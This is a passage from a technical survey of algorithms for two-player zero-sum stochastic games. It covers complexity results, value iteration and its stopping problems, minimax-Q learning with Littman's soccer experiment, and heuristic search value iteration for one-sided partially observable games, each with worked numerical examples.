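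The algorithm takes N to a power proportional to 2ᵏ operations, where N is the size of the graph and k is the number of random positions. This is strongly polynomial for each fixed k, but each additional random position doubles the exponent. With ten random positions, the exponent is 1,024 times as large as with none, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest.

One of their lemmas matters beyond games with few random positions. It gives an algorithm that finds an approximate solution of f = Φf in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of digits of accuracy and the number of digits in 1 − γ. Soleymani and Farina had explained in October that such an algorithm would make it possible to solve simple stochastic games and approximate Shapley's discounted values in polynomial time. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, lists a polynomial-time algorithm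 for optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information (turn-based games) among the advances of late November. The answer to Condon's question is thus yes, and the quasipolynomial bounds of October were the best known for less than two months.

| Result | Games | What it finds | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | Turn-based, discounted | Values and strategies | Strongly polynomial for fixed γ |
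| Zwick, July 2026 | Deterministic, mean payoff | Values and strategies | Subexponential, randomised |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Turn-based, mean payoff, with chance | States worth at least 0 | Quasipolynomial |
| Soleymani and Farina | Simple stochastic games; discounted concurrent games | Exact solutions of the former; approximate values of the latter | Quasipolynomial |
| *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* | Deterministic, discounted or mean payoff | Values and strategies, for payoffs with noise | Polynomial |
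| Lu and colleagues | Turn-based, mean payoff, k random positions | Values and strategies | Strongly polynomial for fixed k |
| The algorithm that Kalai lists | Turn-based, with chance | Optimal strategies | Polynomial |

### Concurrent games are harder

When the players choose at the same time, an algorithm cannot always give the exact value as a fraction, even with discounting, because the value may be irrational, such as 2 − √2. We can instead ask whether the value is at least some number c. Suppose chance first sends the players to one of many small games, each with a different square root in its value. The value of the whole game is then a weighted sum of square roots, which may agree with c to many decimal places. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that questions about exact values in concurrent games are at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, for which nobody then knew a polynomial-time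 algorithm.

Approximation avoids this difficulty, and for discounted games it now takes only polynomial time. Without discounting, even a rough approximation can take an enormous number of rounds. In Hide-or-Run, value iteration from 0 gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so it takes 99 rounds to come within 0.01 of the true value of 1. Hoffman and Karp's method gives the same numbers if it starts with an even chance of hiding and running.

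Now put several hiding posts in a row, each with the same rules:

| | L (wait) | R (throw) |
|---|---|---|
| **T (hide)** | Back to the first post | On to the next post |
| **B (run)** | On to the next post | Lost |

Player 1 gets home from the last post, and the value is still 1 however many posts there are. If the estimate for the first post is 1 − δ, with δ small, the next round raises it by about δ² when there is one post. With two posts, player 1 gains only from the difference between the posts, which is about δ², and the estimate rises by about δ⁴. With three posts, it rises by about δ⁸.

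| Posts | Gain per round at an error of 0.01 | Rounds to come within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 99 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | about 340,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁶ | about 14 trillion |

Computer scientists call an equivalent game Purgatory. In 2011, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen used games of this type to prove that value iteration and policy iteration can both need a doubly exponential number of rounds. With N positions and m actions for each player, this number grows like 2^(m^(cN)), where c is a positive constant.

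The new polynomial algorithm for discounted games does not avoid this problem. For the discounted value to come within 0.01 of the undiscounted value, 1 − γ must be about 10⁻⁴ with one post, 10⁻⁸ with two, 10⁻¹⁶ with three and 10⁻²⁰⁴⁸ with ten. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the number of digits in 1 − γ, but that number doubles with each additional post.

Player 1's strategy has the same problem. To guarantee 0.99 with ten posts using a stationary strategy, Player 1 has to run from the first post with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰²⁴. A player could hardly carry out such a strategy, and the number of digits needed to write it down grows exponentially with the number of posts.

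### When to stop without a discount factor

The error bound for discounted games is γc/(1 − γ), where c is the last change in the estimate. This bound is infinite at γ = 1, so a small change no longer guarantees a small error. In the three-post game, when the error is still 0.01, each round changes the estimate by only about 10⁻¹⁶, close to the smallest change that double-precision arithmetic can register in a number near 1. A program that stops when the estimate stops changing would report about 0.99 with no sign of the error.

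In a game with a target, value iteration from 0 gives only a lower bound, because each estimate leaves out what player 1 could still win later. Knowing when to stop also requires an upper bound. The natural idea is to start a second run from 1 in every state that is not already lost, and to stop when the two runs meet.

The lower and upper estimates may never meet. Suppose player 1 can either wait or take a gamble that wins with probability 0.3. The lower estimate reaches 0.3 after one round. Each round sets the upper estimate to the larger of 0.3 and its previous value, so it stays at 1. In effect, it counts a future win that waiting never brings about. Discounting would prevent this, because each round of waiting would reduce the value of a later win.

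The solution is to find the sets of states in which play could continue forever without reaching the target, and to lower the upper estimate in each set to the best payoff player 1 can get by leaving it. This is harder with two players because player 2 may own some of the states in a set and block an exit. The available exits therefore depend on player 2's strategy, which the algorithm is still computing. Kelmendi, Krämer, Křetínský and Weininger solved the problem for simple stochastic games in 2018 by guessing player 2's choices from the current lower estimates and revising the guess as those estimates improve.

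In concurrent games, such as Hide-or-Run, there may be no best way to leave. In 2025, Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger published upper bounds that converge for concurrent games.

A simpler test works for long-run average payoffs when all states have the same value. Let Fₖ(s) be the value of the total payoff over k stages from state s. If adding one more stage raises this total by at least m and at most M in every state, the long-run value lies between m and M. Player 1 can guarantee an average of at least m per stage, apart from a fixed amount whose effect on the average vanishes as the game goes on, by playing the minimax mixtures of the stage games built from Fₖ. Player 2 can keep the average to at most M in the same way. The test fails in the Big Match because each extra stage adds 1 to the total from one absorbing state and 0 to the total from the other, so the bounds remain 0 and 1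 however large k is.

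## From 1994: learning minimax strategies without knowing the rules

The algorithms so far require known payoffs and transition probabilities. A player who doesn't know them has to learn from play, observing one payoff and one next state at each stage rather than an average over all possible outcomes. The player also sees only the result of the action the opponent chose, but a minimax strategy's guarantee has to hold against every action the opponent could choose.

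### Minimax-Q beside Q-learning

Watkins proposed Q-learning in 1989 for a single player in a Markov decision process. The player keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the payoff from choosing a in s and playing optimally afterwards. After choosing a in s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the player updates

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[(1 − γ)r + γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the largest of the numbers Q(s′, a′). The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the new observation.

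Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), gave each pair of actions its own entry and replaced the maximum by the value of a matrix game. In normalised payoffs, his minimax-Q algorithm is

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α[(1 − γ)r + γV(s′)]

V(s) ← max over x of [min over b of Σ x(a) Q(s, a, b)].

The second line is the linear program from value iteration, and the mixture x that solves it becomes player 1's strategy in state s. To use the first line, player 1 must see the state, both actions, the payoff and the next state. Player 1 must also know γ and the available actions, but does not need to know the transition probabilities.

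In the cycling game of the previous section, where γ = 3/4 and the value is 8, (T, R) pays 24 and play continues with probability 1/3. If V is already 8, the bracket in the first line equals 12 when play continues and 6 when it stops. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 8, the correct entry. With α = 0.1, a single update moves an entry of 8 to 8.4 or 7.8, so α has to shrink over time for the estimate to settle.

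The Top and Bottom game, with one state and γ = 0, shows why the table must include the opponent's action. If player 2 mixes evenly during training, ordinary Q-learning learns a value of 1 for Top and 0 for Bottom. Its policy is then always to play Top, which guarantees only −1. Minimax-Q learns the four entries 3, −1, −1 and 1, and its policy is to play Top with probability 1/3.

### When minimax-Q converges

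Littman had no proof of convergence in 1994. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, supplied one for finite discounted games. It requires that

- play tries every pair of actions in every state infinitely often
- the learning rates for each entry add up to infinity, so that the learner can correct any early error
- the squares of those rates have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out.

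Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the last two conditions. The proof also uses the bound behind Shapley's contraction, which limits how much a matrix game's value can change when its entries change. Szepesvári and Littman (1999) explain the general idea in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, which is to deduce the convergence of an algorithm that updates one entry at a time from the convergence of a simpler algorithm that updates all entries together.

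The first condition depends partly on the opponent. Player 1 can try every row by sometimes choosing at random, but cannot make player 2 try every column. If player 2 never plays Right during training, player 1 learns nothing about the payoffs in that column and may be badly unprepared if player 2 plays it later.

The theorem does not establish how long learning takes. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) derives error bounds for a limited number of steps, but *Deep SOR Minimax Q-learning for Two-player Zero-sum Game* (2025) still calls the question largely underexplored.

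### Littman's soccer experiment

Littman tested the algorithm on a small soccer game. Two players stand on a 4-by-5 grid, and on each turn each player chooses to move one square north, south, east or west, or to stand still. The computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the other player gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point and resets the board. The discount factor γ is 0.9. An attacker has to randomise, because a defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block the attacker indefinitely.

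Littman trained four players for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. In each pair, one player trained against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same kind. All four chose a random action in a fifth of the steps. He then froze their strategies and tested each player against a random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a challenger trained to beat it. Ordinary Q-learning was suitable for training the challengers because playing against a frozen strategy is a Markov decision process.

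| Games won | Minimax-Q, trained against random | Minimax-Q, trained against itself | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Against random** | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| **Against hand-built** | 48.1% | 53.7% | 26.1% | 76.3% |
| **Against its challenger** | 35.0% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |

The four did almost equally well in the first test. In the second, one of the Q-learners did best, but Littman found that it had learned, by luck, a perfect defence against that particular opponent. Both Q-learners had deterministic strategies, and neither scored a goal against its challenger.

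The game is fair, so a minimax strategy should win half its games against even the best challenger. The minimax-Q players won far fewer, which shows that a million steps were not enough. They may have done even worse against the best possible challengers, since the ones they faced also had limited training and may have missed the best reply. Littman's learning rate shrank by a fixed percentage at every step, so even endless training on that schedule would not have met the conditions of the later theorem.

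In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman accepted that an uncooperative training opponent could keep the learner away from much of the game. He preferred the guarantee of R-Max, an algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz. R-Max estimates a model of the game and assumes the highest possible payoff wherever it has too little data, which draws the learner towards unfamiliar situations. Counting the steps it spends learning, it plays nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of steps.

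### How many samples a simulator must supply

The number of observations needed is easier to calculate if the learner has a simulator, or "generative model", that returns a random next state for any state and actions the learner chooses. The opponent can then no longer prevent the learner from observing part of the game.

Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, settled the question for turn-based games, apart from logarithmic factors. If there are |S| states with |A| actions each and stage payoffs lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds ε-optimal strategies with high probability from about

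|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

samples. Here ε measures error in the plain discounted sum. In normalised payoffs, the number of samples per state and action becomes 1/((1 − γ)ε²) for ε below 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 that is about 100,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

No algorithm can do substantially better, because Azar and others had proved the same lower bound for Markov decision processes. Adding an opponent who takes turns therefore barely increases the data needed. In 2019, though, turn-based games still seemed much harder to solve exactly than decision processes.

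In *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020), Zhang, Kakade and colleagues analysed the most obvious method for concurrent games, which is to sample every pair of actions in every state equally often, use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and solve the resulting game. The formula is the same, except that |A||B| replaces |A|. With ten actions per player, there are 100 pairs to sample in each state.

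They proved that this is unavoidable if the learner finds out the payoffs only after sampling, since any pair of actions might matter. If the learner knows the payoffs in advance, their lower bound grows only with |A| + |B|, which is 20 in the same example. For games with a fixed last stage, *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) gives an algorithm whose sample count grows with this sum.

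### Learning from one's own payoffs

A player who never sees the opponent's actions cannot use minimax-Q, because the player cannot tell which Q-table entry to update. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies two players who do not communicate and who each see only the state, their own action and their own payoff.

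For every state s, each player keeps a mixed strategy x(s), a value v(s), and an estimate q(s, a) of what each of the player's own actions a currently earns. The method alternates between two steps.

1. **Learn the stage games.** Hold v fixed for many stages. At each stage, move every mixture slightly towards a smoothed best response to q, play, and update q(s, a) ← (1 − α) q(s, a) + α[(1 − γ)r + γv(s′)].
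2. **Update the values.** Set v(s) to the average of q(s, a) under x(s), then return to the first step.

In the first step, the mixtures must change much more slowly than q, so that q can keep up with an opponent who is also learning. The second step imitates a round of value iteration.

A smoothed best response gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ). If two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4, the better one gets probability 0.88 at τ = 0.1 and 0.55 at τ = 1. Smoothing avoids the abrupt switch that an exact best response makes when the order of the two values changes, but it lowers the payoff that a player's strategy guarantees. In the Top and Bottom game with τ = 1, two smoothed best responders settle on strategies in which player 1 plays Top with probability 0.466, which guarantees only 0.07. With τ = 0.1, the probability is 0.346 and the guarantee is 0.309, close to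 the game's value of 1/3.

A very small τ can also stop the player from learning about worse actions, because the player almost never tries them. At τ = 0.01, with two actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the probability of the worse action can fall to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Chen and colleagues therefore mix in a small share of uniformly random play.

The error is the gap between what player 1 could get by responding optimally to player 2's strategy and what player 1's strategy guarantees. The value lies between these two numbers, so if the gap is at most ε, both strategies are ε-optimal. With the random play added, the number of stages needed to reduce the expected gap to ε grows like 1/ε⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the gap takes about 256 times as many stages.

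This guarantee applies when both players use the method. It also requires that, under every pair of pure stationary strategies, play can get from any state to any other and does not move through the states in a fixed cycle. Games with absorbing states, such as Hide-or-Run, don't meet this condition unless someone restarts them. The proof is also harder because the players update v separately. One player's estimated gain may differ from the other's estimated loss, so the stage games they are trying to solve may not be exactly zero-sum while they are learning.

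### Convergence rates from 2025 and 2026

Simple learning methods for matrix games have long achieved a gap of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but only for the average of all the strategies played so far. The current strategies may keep cycling. Averaging is also awkward when a neural network represents the strategy, because there is no obvious way to average networks.

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that players who see only their own payoffs must learn more slowly if their current strategies are to converge. Take a game in which the entries are player 1's chances of losing a point:

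| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2/3 − e | 1/3 + e |
| **Bottom** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Player 2's minimax strategy is an even mixture for every value of e, but player 1 should play Top 59% of the time if e = 0.05 and 43% of the time if e = −0.05. Against an even mixture, both rows lose exactly half the time in either game, so player 1's results contain no information about e. Player 1 can therefore learn less as player 2 gets closer to the minimax strategy.

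Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* that the faster rate is possible again if players see each other's actions, as firms see their competitors' prices. Player 1 can then estimate each entry of the table separately, even if Player 2 mixes actions evenly. Their algorithm recalculates its strategy only about log t times in t rounds. The best rates that hold with high probability in matrix games are now as follows, with the number of rounds given ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

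| What players see | Strategies judged | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | Average | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |
| Own payoffs | Current | t^(−1/4) | 10⁸ |
| Own payoffs and opponent's actions | Current | t^(−1/2) | 10⁴ |

In October 2026, Zhang's *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* extended the t^(−1/4) rate to discounted stochastic games in which players see only the states and their own actions and payoffs. The best earlier result of this kind, which also covered the players' current strategies at every round, had a rate of about t^(−1/9). A matrix game is a stochastic game with one state, so the lower bound for matrix games applies here too, and the new exponent can't be improved.

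Zhang's algorithm averages new observations quickly but changes the values used in the stage games slowly, and only after play has visited every state at least once since the last change. Each stage game therefore changes at most once between visits to its state. The result requires that the expected time to get from any state to any other never exceeds some fixed number, whatever stationary strategies the players use, but the players need not know that number.

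### Safety against anyone, or profit from a weak opponent

Minimax-Q aims for the guaranteed value, so, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it plays the same strategy even against an opponent it could exploit. In Littman's experiment, a Q-learner and a minimax-Q player were both trained against a random player and then tested against it for 100,000 steps. The Q-learner completed 11,300 games and the minimax-Q player 6,500. Both won over 99% of their games, so the Q-learner won far more games in the same time. However, the Q-learner, unlike the minimax-Q player, could not score against its challenger.

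In *Minimax Value Iteration Applied to Robotic Soccer* (2005), Neto and Lima computed minimax strategies for teams of two in a model with known rules. When each team had one specialist defender, the best strategy was cautious and mostly kept both players defending. In most of their simulations, neither team scored in 10,000 steps.

Chen's and Zhang's algorithms can do better against a weak opponent because they respond to the rewards from their own actions. Researchers call a learner "rational" if it approaches a best response whenever the opponent's strategy converges to a fixed one. Zhang proves this for his algorithm under the same assumption about movement between states, but does not prove a rate. Neither this result nor the convergence theorem protects the learner from an opponent who deliberately keeps changing strategy. Littman had already warned that such an opponent could lead an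 adaptive player to learn a poor strategy and then exploit it.

In a repeated matrix game, a player can largely have both by using a no-regret method, which earns, on average, almost as much as the best fixed mixture would have earned against the opponent's actual actions. The minimax mixture is one of these fixed mixtures, so the player averages at least nearly the value of the game against any opponent. In the Top and Bottom game, the player also averages nearly 3 if player 2 always plays Left. Luring the player with Left doesn't help player 2 either. If player 2 plays Left for the first half of a long game and Right for the second, always playing Top would have averaged 1, so the player averages close to 1 or more.

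This reasoning does not carry over directly to stochastic games, where different actions would have led to different states and perhaps different replies. A single mistake can also have permanent effects. In the Big Match, player 2 can play L until player 1 expects it and then switch to R. If player 1 plays T at that stage, player 1 gets 0 forever.

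## From 2017: computing strategies when only one player sees everything

The algorithms and learning methods described so far need players who can see the state. A guard searching a building for an intruder cannot see where the intruder is, although the intruder can. In a one-sided game like this, player 2 (the intruder) sees everything and player 1 (the guard) sees only signals. In Aumann and Maschler's games, player 1 had the extra information instead. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2017) presented the first general-purpose algorithm that approximates optimal strategies for discounted one-sided games to any desired accuracy.

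### What each player sees

Both players know the rules, the discount factor and the probability of each starting state. At each stage, player 2 sees the state, and then both players choose their actions at the same time. Player 1 then receives a signal whose probabilities depend on the state and both actions. Player 2 sees this signal and player 1's action. Player 1 does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the state.

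Both players therefore know everything that player 1 has seen and done. Player 2 also knows which mixtures it has used, so it can use Bayes' rule to work out what player 1 should believe about the state. This removes the need for nested beliefs, and a single belief about the state can replace the state in Shapley's recursion.

Few real opponents know everything, but Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, defend the assumption of a fully informed opponent as a worst case. Someone defending a computer network does not know which machines an attacker has taken over, and can hardly tell how much the attacker has learned from inside. A strategy that guarantees some payoff against an all-knowing attacker guarantees at least as much against a less informed one, because the all-knowing attacker could ignore the extra information.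 The same reasoning applies to an autonomous vehicle that has to guess whether a pedestrian is about to cross. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), which covers planning when the planner is unsure which of several models is right, likewise evaluates a plan by its worst-case result against a fully informed player.

Such caution can leave player 1 with far less than was achievable if the opponent turns out to be uninformed. In the game with two tables from 1966, player 1 gets 1/4 per stage if neither player knows which table is being used, and 0 if only player 2 knows.

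### A recursion over beliefs

Let p(s) be the probability that player 1 gives to state s. Fix a strategy of player 1, and let g(s) be what it guarantees from state s. Player 2 sees the starting state before acting, and can choose the most damaging reply for that state. From the belief p, the strategy therefore guarantees

Σ p(s)g(s),

which is a linear function of p. The value V(p) is the highest of these linear functions at p, or more exactly their supremum. A supremum of linear functions is convex, so V is convex.

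If player 2 did not see the state, they would have to use the same reply in every state, and a strategy's guarantee would no longer be linear. Because V is convex, when a message splits player 1's belief p into two possible new beliefs, the average value at the new beliefs is at least V(p), so news about the state never hurts player 1. In Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the long-run value is concave because the minimising player receives the news.

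To write the recursion, let x(a) be player 1's probabilities for this stage. They cannot depend on the state. Player 2's can, so write them y(b | s). If player 1 plays a and receives signal o, the new belief p′ gives state s′ a probability proportional to

Σ over s and b of p(s) y(b | s) P(o, s′ | s, a, b),

where P is the probability that the rules give to the signal and the next state. In normalised payoffs, the minimax operator over beliefs is

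HV(p) = max over x of min over y of { (1 − γ)E[r(s, a, b)] + γ Σ over a and o of P(a, o)V(p′) }.

Player 2's mixture affects both today's payoff and how much player 1 learns from the signal. An action that hurts player 1 today may therefore be a bad choice for player 2 if player 2 would use it in only one state.

The maximum and minimum can be swapped by a general form of von Neumann's theorem, because the expression in braces is linear in x for fixed y and convex in y for fixed x, the latter because V is convex. Horák and colleagues prove that H is a contraction with factor γ on convex functions and that the value of the game is the only fixed point of H. The value exists by a minimax theorem for finite discounted games. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) had already given such a recursion for pursuers chasing a fully informed evader.

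Applying H exactly and repeatedly soon becomes infeasible. Even without player 2, when the game is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), each application of the basic method turns k linear functions into as many as |A|k^|O|, where there are |A| actions and |O| signals. With two actions and two signals, one function can become 2, then 8, then 128, then 32,768.

### A guard and an intruder

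A small example shows what V looks like. An intruder is in an office or a warehouse. At each stage the guard, player 1, searches one room, and the intruder chooses which room to be in at the next stage. If the intruder is in the room being searched, the guard always finds them in the office but finds them in the warehouse with probability 1/2. The guard gets 0 per stage before the capture and 1 per stage from the capture on. The guard's only signal is whether the search succeeded, and γ = 3/4.

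Let p be the probability that the intruder is in the office, and let v be the lowest value at any belief. An intruder who escapes can pick the next room with any probabilities, and so can always bring the guard to the belief where the value is v. The guard therefore gets

- p + (1 − p)·¾v by searching the office
- ½(1 − p) + ½(1 + p)·¾v by searching the warehouse.

These are equal at p = 1/3, where the larger of the two is smallest. At this p, v = 1/3 + v/2, so v = 2/3. After every escape, the intruder should go to the office one time in three. Substituting this value of v turns the two expressions into ½ + ½p and ¾ − ¼p. V(p) is the larger of them, a convex function with a kink at 1/3. If the intruder is equally likely to start in either room, the value of the game is 3/4.

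### Searching where the bounds disagree

Smith and Simmons introduced heuristic search value iteration for POMDPs in 2004. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček extended it to one-sided games. Like Buffet and colleagues' search for games with visible states, the algorithm considers only situations that could matter from a given start, and it keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value.

The lower bound is the maximum of a set of linear functions, and player 1 has a strategy that guarantees each one. The algorithm starts with the strategy that plays every action equally often. Against a guard who searches at random, the intruder should always go to the warehouse. The guard's payoff from the warehouse then solves g = ¼ + ¾·¾g, which gives 4/7, and the payoff from the office is 5/7. The first lower bound is therefore 4/7 + p/7.

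The upper bound consists of beliefs paired with numbers that the value cannot exceed. The first pairs come from the easier game in which player 1 sees the state as well. A guard who can see the intruder gets 1 if the intruder is in the office. In the warehouse the payoff solves u = ½ + ½·¾u, so it is 4/5. Because V is convex, it lies on or below the straight line between two such points, so the first upper bound is 0.8 + 0.2p. (The algorithm also limits how steeply this bound can change between beliefs, but the limit plays no part in this example.)

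The search then proceeds as follows.

1. At the current belief, solve the stage game twice, using the lower bound and then the upper bound for the value of tomorrow's beliefs.
2. Add the linear function that player 1's solution of the lower game guarantees to the lower bound. Add the current belief, paired with the value of the upper game, to the upper bound.
3. Work out where each action and signal would lead if player 1 used the mixture from the upper game and player 2 the one from the lower game. At each of these beliefs, see by how much the gap between the bounds exceeds the permitted gap, and multiply by the probability of getting there. Move to the belief with the largest result and return to step 1.
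4. When no such belief exceeds its permitted gap, go back through the earlier beliefs and update each of them again.
5. Start again from the initial belief, and stop once its gap is at most ε.

The permitted gap after t stages is roughly ε/γᵗ, because errors further in the future count for less.

Step 1 is a linear program. For the lower bound, the unknowns are the probabilities x(a), a number z(s) for each state, and a function gₐₒ for each action a and signal o. Each gₐₒ is a weighted average of the linear functions found so far. The program maximises Σ p(s)z(s), where for every state s and every action b of player 2

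z(s) ≤ Σ over a of x(a)[(1 − γ)r(s, a, b) + γ Σ over o and s′ of P(o, s′ | s, a, b)gₐₒ(s′)].

Each state has its own constraint because player 2 can react to the state. The program can remain linear by treating each product of x(a) and gₐₒ as a single unknown, a combination of the stored functions with weights that add up to x(a).

### The updates in numbers

Suppose the guard starts with p = 1/2 and wants a gap of at most 0.07. The bounds there are 0.643 and 0.900.

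In the lower game, the guard's worst case for tomorrow is that the intruder goes to the warehouse, where the bound is 4/7, or 3/7 after discounting. Searching the office earns ½ + ½·3/7 = 5/7, and searching the warehouse earns ¼ + ¾·3/7 = 4/7. The guard should search the office first and then, based on the current lower bound, search at random. This plan guarantees 1 if the intruder starts in the office and 3/7 otherwise, so the new linear function is 3/7 + 4p/7.

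In the upper game, the intruder again goes to the warehouse, for a discounted value of 0.6. Searching the office earns 0.8 and searching the warehouse earns 0.7, so the algorithm adds the belief 1/2 with the number 0.8. One update has cut the gap from 0.257 to 0.086.

If the guard searches the office and finds nobody, the intruder was in the warehouse and, in the solution of the lower game, stays there, so the next belief is p = 0. The bounds there are 0.571 and 0.800, and their gap of 0.229 exceeds the permitted 0.093. In the update at p = 0, the guard searches the warehouse, which raises the lower bound to 5/7 and leaves the upper bound unchanged. Another failed search would lead to p = 0 again, where the gap is now 0.086 and the permitted gap has grown to 0.124, so the algorithm turns back.

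The update at p = 0 added the function 5/7 − 2p/7 to the lower bound, and the warehouse is no longer the intruder's best place according to that bound. The bound's lowest point is now 13/21, at p = 1/3. Updating the bound at the starting belief again gives ½ + ½·¾·13/21 = 0.732.

| Step | Belief | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 0.643 | 0.900 | 0.257 |
| First update | 1/2 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 0.086 |
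| Second update | 0 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 0.086 |
| Third update | 1/2 | 0.732 | 0.800 | 0.068 |

The search stops here, with the true value of 0.75 between the bounds.

Proving that the search always stops is harder than for a single player. In a POMDP, the current belief, the action and the signal determine the next belief. In a game, the next belief also depends on player 2's mixture, so the search could keep reaching new beliefs that are very close to ones it has already finished. Horák and colleagues therefore make the permitted gaps slightly smaller than ε/γᵗ. With this extra accuracy, finishing one belief also finishes every belief within some small distance D of it. Only finitely many beliefs can all be more than D apart, so the search must end.

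### Why a belief is not enough to play from

Even with a good approximation of V, player 1 can do badly in a one-sided game by keeping a belief up to date, solving the stage game at that belief, and playing the resulting mixture. The guard example shows why this method can fail, although it works for POMDPs.

Suppose the guard searches the office first and finds nobody. If the intruder plays optimally, the guard should now believe p = 1/3, where searching either room is worth 2/3. Solving the stage game from this belief allows the guard to choose the office again, at this stage and every later one. An intruder who notices can stay in the warehouse forever. The guard then gets only 1/2 on average from the start, instead of 3/4.

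The operator H is correct, but it uses the belief that follows from player 2's actual mixture. Player 1 never sees that mixture and has to assume one, so a guarantee cannot depend on the belief, as is also true for the uninformed player in Aumann and Maschler's games. Horák and colleagues make the same point with matching pennies, in which player 2 secretly chooses a side of a coin and player 1 then has to match it. If player 1 assumes even odds, always guessing tails looks as good as any other strategy, but it loses every time if player 2 always chooses heads.

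Their solution adapts continual resolving, a technique from poker programs. Besides a belief, player 1 carries forward a payoff bound for every state.

1. Start with the linear function that is highest at the initial belief. It gives the payoff that player 1 must still secure from each state.
2. Solve the linear program for the lower bound with the extra condition that z(s) is at least this payoff in every state.
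3. Draw an action a from the resulting mixture and play it. After signal o, the function gₐₒ from the program becomes the new bound.

With the exact values, the guard starts with bounds of 1 for the office and 1/2 for the warehouse, which average 3/4. After an unsuccessful search of the office, the bound is 2/3 for both rooms. If the guard now searches the office with probability x, the payoff is ½ + ½x when the intruder is there and ¾ − ¼x when the intruder is in the warehouse. Both are at least 2/3 only if x = 1/3. The extra condition rules out searching the office every time, which the belief alone could not do.

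To see why the method works, suppose player 1 follows it for t stages and then plays arbitrarily. The payoff from each state can fall short of the bound by at most γᵗ times the range of possible payoffs, and this shortfall shrinks to zero as t grows. The guarantee doesn't depend on the belief, so a wrong belief can't push the payoff below the bound, though it may make player 1 miss a chance to exceed it.

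Yan, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, point out a practical problem with assuming a particular mixture for player 2. If the real player 2 takes an action to which that mixture gives zero probability, the true state can drop out of player 1's belief, which may even become empty. They therefore assume that player 2 chooses every action with equal probability, which keeps every possible state in the belief. But the belief may then contain very many states, which makes the linear programs large.

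### How the informed player plays

Player 2 has an easier task because it knows which mixtures it has used. At each stage, player 2 solves the stage game from the upper bound at an inferred belief, looks at the true state, and plays the mixture for that state. After seeing player 1's action and signal, it updates the inferred belief by Bayes' rule.

The inferred belief is what player 1 would believe if player 1 knew player 2's strategy, and it is the right belief to use for a guarantee. Player 1's actual belief may be entirely different. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 keeps the payoff, averaged over the possible starting states, at or below the upper bound at the initial belief.

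The intruder could not achieve this with a strategy computed for the version of the game in which the guard sees everything. Under that strategy, the intruder always goes to the warehouse. A guard who cannot see but guesses this gets 0.8 from then on, compared with 2/3 against an intruder who mixes.

The guarantee covers the value at the start, but as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, this way of playing cannot take full advantage of mistakes that player 1 makes later. If the guard searches the office every time, the optimal intruder still goes there one time in three, and the guard gets 2/3 after each escape. If the intruder always stayed in the warehouse, the guard would get 0. Minimax play usually has this limitation, and knowing the state doesn't remove it.

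### How large a game the search can solve

Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček tested their algorithm on three kinds of security game, with γ = 0.95. They scaled the payoffs so the values lay in a range of 100 points, and generally stopped the search when the gap reached 1.

| Games | Largest size | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Two pursuers chase an evader on a grid | 1,299 states, 34,807 transitions | 9 seconds for a 3 × 3 grid, 3.5 hours for 3 × 6 |
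| Defenders watch two checkpoint zones that an intruder must cross | 4,656 states, 121,239 transitions | 27 minutes for the largest game, 3.5 hours for one with 964 states |
| A patroller must reach an attacked location in time | 856 states, 6,409 transitions | Under 12 minutes if an attack takes 3 stages; some runs unfinished after 10 hours if it takes 4 |

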